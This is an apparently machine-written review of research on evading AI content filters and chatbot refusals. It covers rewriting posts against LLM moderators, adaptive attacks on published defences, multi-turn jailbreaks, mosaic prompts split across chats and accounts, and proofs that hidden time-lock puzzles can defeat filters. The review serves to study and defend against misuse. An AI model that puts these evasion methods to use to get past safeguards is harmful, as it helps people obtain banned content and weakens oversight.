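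Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts before any rewriting, so the low result for Qwen3-32B means that twelve rounds of rewriting by this weaker evader achieved almost nothing. Some of the gap between it and DeepSeek may come from the grading, because the replacement models also rated whether the meaning survived. The 80% average therefore describes one fairly capable and cooperative evader. A person fluent in Chinese slang might do better than DeepSeek, and someone who makes little effort might do much worse.

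Another experiment gives an idea of how much the filter's feedback helps with evasion. The researchers took 1,000 finished rewrites for each of three filters and ran them unchanged through the other two.

| Filter | Original posts | Rewrites made against another filter | Rewrites made against this filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 48.7% and 52.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50.3% and 52.5% | 73.2% |
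| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 52.9% and 55.4% | 73.0% |

A rewrite made for one filter has roughly an even chance of getting past another. Users who copy a rewrite that worked on another filter gain about 17 points over the original wording, and those who can test against the actual filter gain about another 20. Feedback from the filter accounts for around half of the total improvement, so a company has a good reason to limit how much feedback users get.

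The evader in this study saw the filter's reasons as well as its decisions, which is unusually detailed feedback. The Roblox players who reworded their messages saw only hash signs where the blocked text had been. Jian and colleagues didn't test an evader that sees only the decisions, which would be closer to what most platforms show.

### Training on past violations

Jian and colleagues also tested three small models as filters, before and after training them on 5,000 expert-labelled posts from a live moderation service. Half the posts were harmful and half harmless, and they covered the same five kinds of violation as the test.

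| Small model used as the filter | Successful rewrites before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved, by three points, mainly because it stopped more pornography. The gain is probably real, since results typically varied by less than a point when the researchers repeated some tests of the untrained models. But Qwen3-4B still let through nearly nine in ten rewrites.

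Sangfor's large gains from retraining its filter don't necessarily contradict this, because Sangfor tested each new version on messages people had already written. In Jian and colleagues' test, the evader started again after the training and adapted to the new version. Sangfor also trained on one known threat at a time, while the Alibaba team trained once on a broad mixture of past posts. The training may have helped the small models with ordinary violations, but the researchers compared original and rewritten posts only for the seven large models.

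### Does the harmful meaning survive?

The rating model receives the original post along with the rewrite, but a reader on the platform sees only the rewrite and may not understand a disguise that is obvious to someone who knows the original. A rating of 3 is also rather generous. For adverts with contact details, it means that a person could recover them only with a good deal of thought, and many potential customers wouldn't bother.

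Jian and colleagues had people check 438 rewrites that had passed the filters of all 13 models (counting each small model twice, before and after training). The checkers found the harmful meaning intact in 228 of the 272 rewrites that the rating model had counted as successes (84%) and in 128 of the 166 that it had rejected (77%). The rating model therefore barely distinguished rewrites that kept the harmful meaning from those that lost it.

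The researchers call their success rate a conservative lower bound because the rating model rejected so many rewrites that people could understand. That isn't quite right, since about one in six of the successes it counted was wrong in the other direction. If the same proportions hold for the seven leading models, the true average is at least

0.84 × 80.3% ≈ 67%

and could be as high as 82%, depending on how many of the remaining rewrites the filters blocked and how many were only too obscure for the rating model. Either way, the rewriting clearly worked.

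The written policies probably made evasion easier, because they required each model to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, to avoid disrupting ordinary users. Jian and colleagues argue that this leniency alone can't explain the rise from 38% to 80%, because the models had the same instructions before and after the rewriting. Leniency could still explain part of the rise, since rewriting makes the evidence less clear and the policies favour passing unclear cases.

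A platform could instead set its filter to block any post it can't classify with confidence. The filter would then catch more of the rewrites, but it would also block more harmless posts that use slang, jokes or unusual spelling. The study included no harmless posts, so it can't show how many would be blocked. Its results also come from public posts in Chinese and may not apply to other languages or to chatbot requests. Models newer than these seven are now available and may do better.

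### Jailbreaks that at least one filter catches

In their pipeline study, published in December 2025, Xin and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They ran ten published jailbreak methods against seven models, filtering both the request and the answer, and found that at least one of their six filters could detect nearly every attack.

Detection by "at least one" of the six filters is a weak standard, because an evader has to beat only the filter a company uses, and one of the six, Prompt Guard, blocked every harmless request in the same study. The results for o3 are better evidence. When o3 guarded GPT-4o, it missed no more than 4% of the prompts from any of the eight methods tested on that model. Llama Guard, which wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests than o3, missed between 3% and 48% of the attack prompts at both stages, depending on the method.

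These undetected shares aren't success rates, and they can understate what a persistent person could achieve. Several of the methods revise a prompt repeatedly, but they base the revisions on the model's answers and don't receive the filter's decisions. The researchers also couldn't make large numbers of attempts because their budget for querying commercial models was limited. Their study is good evidence that filters stop people who reuse published jailbreaks, but weak evidence about anyone who revises a request until it passes the filter.

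### Attackers with few limits

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. They assumed that the attacker had a great deal of computing power, and their attacks got past all 12. They also ran a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. The participants succeeded in every scenario used to compare them with a fixed set of known attacks, which succeeded in none.

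Some of the defences relied on carefully written instructions to the model, and others on training it with examples of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that tuned instructions could stop a fixed collection of attacks without making the model noticeably harder to attack in new ways. Similarly, training Jian and colleagues' small filters on past violations barely helped against an evader who could respond.

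The researchers set out to test whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take, so success rates above 90% don't mean that nine out of ten users could get through. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day on a cluster of ordinary processors is enough to defeat it. That standard is sensible for protecting against a well-funded attacker, but a filter that fails it can still help a company stop casual misuse. Many of the 12 defences also address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document or web page that the model processes. The user may be the victim of such an attack, so those results are weaker evidence about users who reword their own requests.

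### Pressing on after a refusal

Someone whose request fails can also continue the conversation by explaining the request, changing the subject, or asking for a smaller part. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report that the technology company Cisco published in May, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies this way. They gave each model 2,006 single prompts and, separately, several hundred multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt.

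| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Persistence appears to help a great deal against most of these models. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often. Switching on reasoning, which makes a model work through a problem before it answers, halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok.

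Attacks on Amazon's model succeeded less often over several turns than with single prompts, as did attacks on the other two Nova models in the study. The two tests used different attacks, which is a more plausible explanation than extra turns making an attack less likely to work. Cisco's team chose the single prompts partly because they often succeed, and those prompts may have suited the Nova models' particular weaknesses. The difference in attacks may also explain part of the rise for the other models. To isolate the effect of persistence, Cisco would have to start both tests from the same requests.

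Conley and Chang's report also measures refusals rather than filtering, because they tested the models without the content filters that a finished product might have. Their figures therefore bear on *c*, the share of passed requests that the model answers. Xin and colleagues did test a multi-turn attack with filters in place. Against GPT-4o, only about 4% of attempts got past Llama Guard and about 1% got past o3, apparently because the harmful purpose was plain by the end of the conversation.

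In July 2026, Constantin reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also gives success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the highest multi-turn rate in the May report, which was Grok's rate across all topics, so it probably isn't the rate for questions about biological weapons and shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

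### Why the results differ

| Study | Feedback the evader received | What stood in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | The filter's decisions and reasons | One filter on the post | 73–89% succeeded against leading models |
| Xin and colleagues | At most the model's answers | Filters on the request and the answer | 0–4% undetected with o3 guarding GPT-4o |
| Nasr and colleagues | Whatever the attack needed | One published defence at a time | Over 90% succeeded for most defences |
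| Conley and Chang | The model's replies | The model's own refusals | 8–88% succeeded in multi-turn attacks |

The definition of success alone can reverse a comparison. Jian and colleagues count each post separately, so a method that works on half of the posts has a success rate of 50%. In Anthropic's red-teaming, a tester who got answers to three of eight questions would have failed, but counting each question separately would have given that tester three successes.

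A filter's breadth also affects how easily users can evade it. Unlike a narrow weapons filter, the filters in the Alibaba study had to block gambling adverts but pass warnings about fraud, block pornography but pass medical advice, and block abuse but pass angry complaints. Harmless posts on these subjects are common and resemble the banned ones, so a user rewriting a blocked post has plenty of legitimate language to imitate.

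A chatbot company has an advantage over a social network because it can filter the model's answers as well as what users write. Someone writing a post controls every character the filter checks, but a chatbot user has only indirect control over the answer, which has to contain something harmful to be of any use. Xin and colleagues tested a jailbreak that hides the request inside a programming task. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of these requests to GPT-4o, but 59% of the answers. Llama Guard flagged 39% of the requests and 85% of the answers. Users can also ask for a disguised answer, but then both the request and the answer have to get past the filter.

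Checking the answer also allows a company to be less strict about the request. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of arranging these checks, using Microsoft's filter and 1,250 prompts, many of them harmful, written by trained annotators. Checking both request and answer exposed users to the least harmful content. Checking only the answer let more useful replies through, because the model often responded safely to requests that a filter would have blocked. However, the user has to wait for the check, and an agent may act on a harmful instruction before the filter examines its reply.

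Hu and colleagues also tried replacing a flagged answer with a safe rewrite instead of an error message, which recovered most of the blocked conversations without any observed increase in harmful ones. Nobody in their study tried to get around the filter. A polite, safe answer might also give a persistent evader less to learn from, because it is less obviously a block.

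## Is there a limit to what any filter can catch?

The evaders in these studies beat particular filters, so the studies don't show whether a better filter could have stopped them all. Computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can stop every evader. Their proofs concern the worst case, though, and evading a filter may be too much trouble for most people. Other researchers have therefore modeled filtering as a game in which each side weighs effort against reward.

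### Any answer could be in code

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem (1953), that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in some specified way. People ask language models to write and run programs, so no filter can correctly sort all such requests into harmful and harmless.

The theorem limits real filters less than it seems to. It assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers or to messages of limited length. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A company can block any program its filter can't verify, and so wrongly block some harmless programs instead of missing harmful ones.

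Their second proof does cover messages of limited length. Suppose a filter checks only answers and passes a recipe for sponge cake. The user and the model might have agreed on a code in which that recipe stands for a banned text. Such a code exists for every answer the filter allows, and the answer doesn't show whether the user has one. A filter required to block every banned text, coded or not, would therefore have to block every answer.

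The proof by Glukhov and colleagues assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter sees only the answer. Anthropic's newer filter doesn't meet the second assumption because it judges the request and the answer together, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

To disguise a banned text as a cake recipe, users would have to design a code around that text, so they would already need to have it. Users who don't have it need a general cipher, which usually produces gibberish that a filter can flag as suspicious.

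### Harmful answers from harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can get around even a filter that judges every message perfectly. The user divides a banned task into parts that are harmless on their own, asks for each part in a separate chat and puts the answers together. The researchers call this a mosaic prompt.

Even a model that may answer only "yes" or "no" could pass on a banned text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions, and the company would have a good chance of noticing an account that asked that many.

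A mosaic prompt, which splits a task into separate requests, also requires the user to know how the parts fit together. A model that supplies single letters reveals nothing new, because only someone who already has the text knows which letters to ask for. Mosaic prompts therefore most help people who understand a task's structure but lack some of the pieces. In tests from *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), splitting up tasks helped attackers only modestly with cybersecurity questions and somewhat more with biology.

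A company can respond to requests split across chats by looking at more than one chat. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a filter that searches for earlier requests with the same goal, even if they are worded very differently, and judges them together. How often people split requests this way on real services is unknown, since only the companies' private logs could show it.

Searching past requests works best if the company can tell which ones came from the same person. Suppose a harmful task requires the answers to three questions, each of which thousands of people ask for innocent reasons. The filter can block the third question if one account asks all three, but if the person asks each question from a different new account, the filter can't distinguish those accounts from innocent new users. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that in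 this situation stronger protection necessarily blocks more harmless requests. Making it harder to open several accounts could therefore help more than any change to the filter's rules.

### A puzzle too slow for the filter

Companies like filters that cost less to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that there can be evasions no such filter can catch.

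Their proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two primes. For example, with *n* = 5 × 11 = 55 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the answer is 16.

Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Someone who knows the two primes can instead divide 1,024 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, keep the remainder, 24, and work out 2^24, which also leaves 16 after division by 55. This shortcut saves little here, but with huge primes and a billion squarings, it lets the person who chose the primes find the answer almost at once. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

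In the proof, the evader encrypts a harmful request so that the answer to a puzzle unlocks it, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking message. A writer can phrase any message in many ways, and the choice of phrasing can carry hidden data. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and follow it. A filter that has to decide much faster can't distinguish the message from an innocent one.

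Ball and colleagues prove only that this can happen with some model. They designed the model for the purpose and concede that its behaviour is contrived. An ordinary chatbot isn't designed to search innocent messages for hidden puzzles. The researchers reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes matter in practice. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network using a flaw that experts had once considered theoretical.

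The company could still check such a model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filtering answers. It holds even for filters with more computing time than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem is much less relevant to an answer that any expert would recognise as instructions for a weapon.

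The company could also use a filter that reads activations the model has already computed, as Anthropic's probe does. The theorems don't cover such a filter, because they apply only to filters with no access to the model's internals.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, because intelligence can't be separated from judgment. If "safe" means guaranteed against every possible attack, their theorems support that conclusion for the models they construct. But a filter can be worth having without that guarantee if experts need hours to get past it, as they have with the strongest filters.

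### Spammers on a budget

Email providers faced evasion long before chatbots existed. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains when a message gets through but loses some of that gain with every change made to it. Disguising a message makes sense only if a disguise that works would leave some of the gain.

The researchers tested this on 2,893 emails, 481 of which were spam. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that estimated how likely it was that a spammer had altered a more obvious message to produce the one it received. This filter missed 93 spam messages and didn't block any legitimate email.

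Synonyms were harder to deal with than added words. When the spammer replaced words with others of similar meaning, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the improved one still missed 164. Blocklists are also weak against synonyms.

The improved filter had a big advantage because it was designed using information about how much of a burden each change was for the spammer and how the spammer would choose among them. The spammer knew exactly how the ordinary filter worked, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. The ordinary filter's complete failure may therefore overstate what a real spammer could do.

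When Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a filter keep responding to each other, they never reached a stable state. The spammer added words typical of legitimate email, and the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped those words, the filter unlearned the association, and the words worked again. Sangfor retrains on old data as well as new to prevent this kind of forgetting.

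### When does tightening deter people?

The spammer's calculation also applies to chatbot users. Suppose 1,000 people want the same kind of harmful answer. Of these, 700 would spend up to 5 minutes getting it, 200 would spend up to 30 minutes, and 100 would spend up to five hours. Finding another service that will answer takes 20 minutes. Each person takes the quickest route, or gives up if it would take longer than they are willing to spend.

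| Time needed to reword past the filter | Reword | Go elsewhere | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 300 | 700 |

Raising the rewording time from 2 minutes to 4 deters nobody. Raising it to 10 deters 700 people. Raising it to 60 deters nobody else, because the remaining 300 go to the other service, but the company would record a fall in harmful output to zero.

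If no other service would answer, the same increase from 10 minutes to 60 would deter another 200 people and leave 100 rewording. Whether tightening a filter deters people or sends them to another service can therefore depend on what other companies do.

Evasion takes less time per question when people reuse a method. Someone who spends an hour finding a method and then asks 100 questions has spent 36 seconds per answer. If that person posts the method online, rewording may take everyone two minutes again, and all 1,000 people can get through.

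Real people don't know in advance how long they will need, and some stop because they are bored or afraid of losing their account. But harmless users face much the same choice, so a student willing to spend five minutes on an innocent question will give up at the same point as the 700.

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied how to set a rule when both honest and dishonest people can respond to it. One of their examples is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Suppose the school wants families who already own at least 50 books, and every family is willing to buy up to 20 more to get a place. If the school asks for 50, families who started with only 30 will get in. If it asks for 70, only families who started with at least 50 can qualify, but those with 50 to 69 have to buy books they don't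 need.

A company that expects people to reword requests to get past its filter can lower the filter's threshold for blocking. This catches more disguised requests, but people whose harmless requests fall close to the threshold then have to reword them too.

Training a classifier to account for how people will respond to it can make it much more accurate. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced Hardt and colleagues' experimental set-up, which used data on spammers. A classifier that was right 81% of the time fell to about 54% once people could respond to it (guessing would have scored 50%). A version trained with the right assumption about how people would respond scored about 80%.

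That version had a good estimate of how hard each change would be to make. Companies rarely have such an estimate for language, where a single forum post can cut the time a change takes from an hour to a minute. Even when the difficulty of each change is known, the best rule can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues' method is fast when each possible input has its own price, as with books. They proved that without that restriction, no fast method can reliably get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a rule that is better than its close alternatives is computationally hard in general.

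### The price of banning sound-alikes

Evasion can also burden the company or government doing the filtering. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) estimated this burden for Weibo, a Chinese social network. Their program replaced each censored keyword with a sound-alike, chosen at random from 20 candidates made of common characters. Because the choice was random, Weibo couldn't stop the method by banning one popular substitute.

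In one experiment, researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and used new accounts to post both the originals and versions altered by substitution. After 48 hours, 326 of the originals and 337 of the altered posts were still visible, which was not a significant difference. Among posts that Weibo removed individually, the altered ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours.

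That comparison is based on only 31 originals. Another 195 originals and 62 altered posts disappeared in other ways, presumably because Weibo blocked or froze six of the 12 accounts. The delay may well be real, and a few extra hours can matter a lot for news, but the threefold difference is uncertain.

For 605 of the 608 altered posts, most native speakers who read the post reported no difficulty. But they correctly guessed all the censored words in only about 30% of readings. They may often have understood the general subject without recovering the detail the censor wanted to hide.

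Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues then considered how Weibo could respond. Banning the substitutes for all 422 keywords in their study would block about 20 million innocent posts a day, or 20% of everything people posted. Alternatively, Weibo could pay people to check the matches. Each keyword would produce about 47,000 false matches a day, and at 50 posts a minute,

47,000 ÷ 50 = 940 minutes

or more than 15 hours of work. For all 422 keywords, that comes to about 6,600 hours a day, enough to keep over 800 people busy on eight-hour shifts.

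These are rough estimates, not Weibo's actual costs. The 47,000 appears to be the average for one substitute, so checking all 20 would take longer. But adding up the figures for each keyword counts some posts more than once. A language model could now do much of this checking for far less than 800 salaries, although Yang and colleagues found that models still missed some disguised Chinese that people could read.

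### Simulated evaders

*Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to simulate how users' language changes under moderation. Two simulated users tried to exchange forbidden information while a keyword filter and a supervising model, GPT-3.5, checked each turn. When the supervisor stopped a conversation, it explained why, and the users revised their approach before the next round.

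In one task, each user had to convey a number from 1 to 100 without mentioning numbers. One hinted at 58 by describing a balanced seesaw. GPT-4 learned faster than GPT-3.5, and by round 7 its conversations lasted as long as GPT-3.5's did in round 17. Both models also improved at conveying the information, but they remained far from accurate on abstract material like numbers.

In a follow-up, *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four newer models, each in 15 trials of 50 rounds. They gave the simulated users a pool of strategies to combine and alter, keeping those that worked. Evasion and accuracy rose together. Accuracy stayed low when the users had to convey four-digit passwords, but was noticeably higher when they were arranging an illegal pet sale, where there are many indirect ways to describe an animal.

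Some of the rise in accuracy comes from the scoring. Any conversation that the supervisor stopped scored zero, so average accuracy rises when more conversations finish, even if the users don't communicate any more clearly. The supervisor also kept the same instructions throughout, so the simulation shows evaders learning to beat a fixed filter but can't show whether regular updates would have kept up with them.

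Evaders on social media can disguise their messages only so much, because other people have to understand them. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) defines Majority Understandable Modulation as the point beyond which more disguise still helps a message evade detection but most readers can no longer understand it. A filter that forces people past this point protects most readers even when it misses the message. This limit doesn't apply to chatbots, where only the model has to understand the request.
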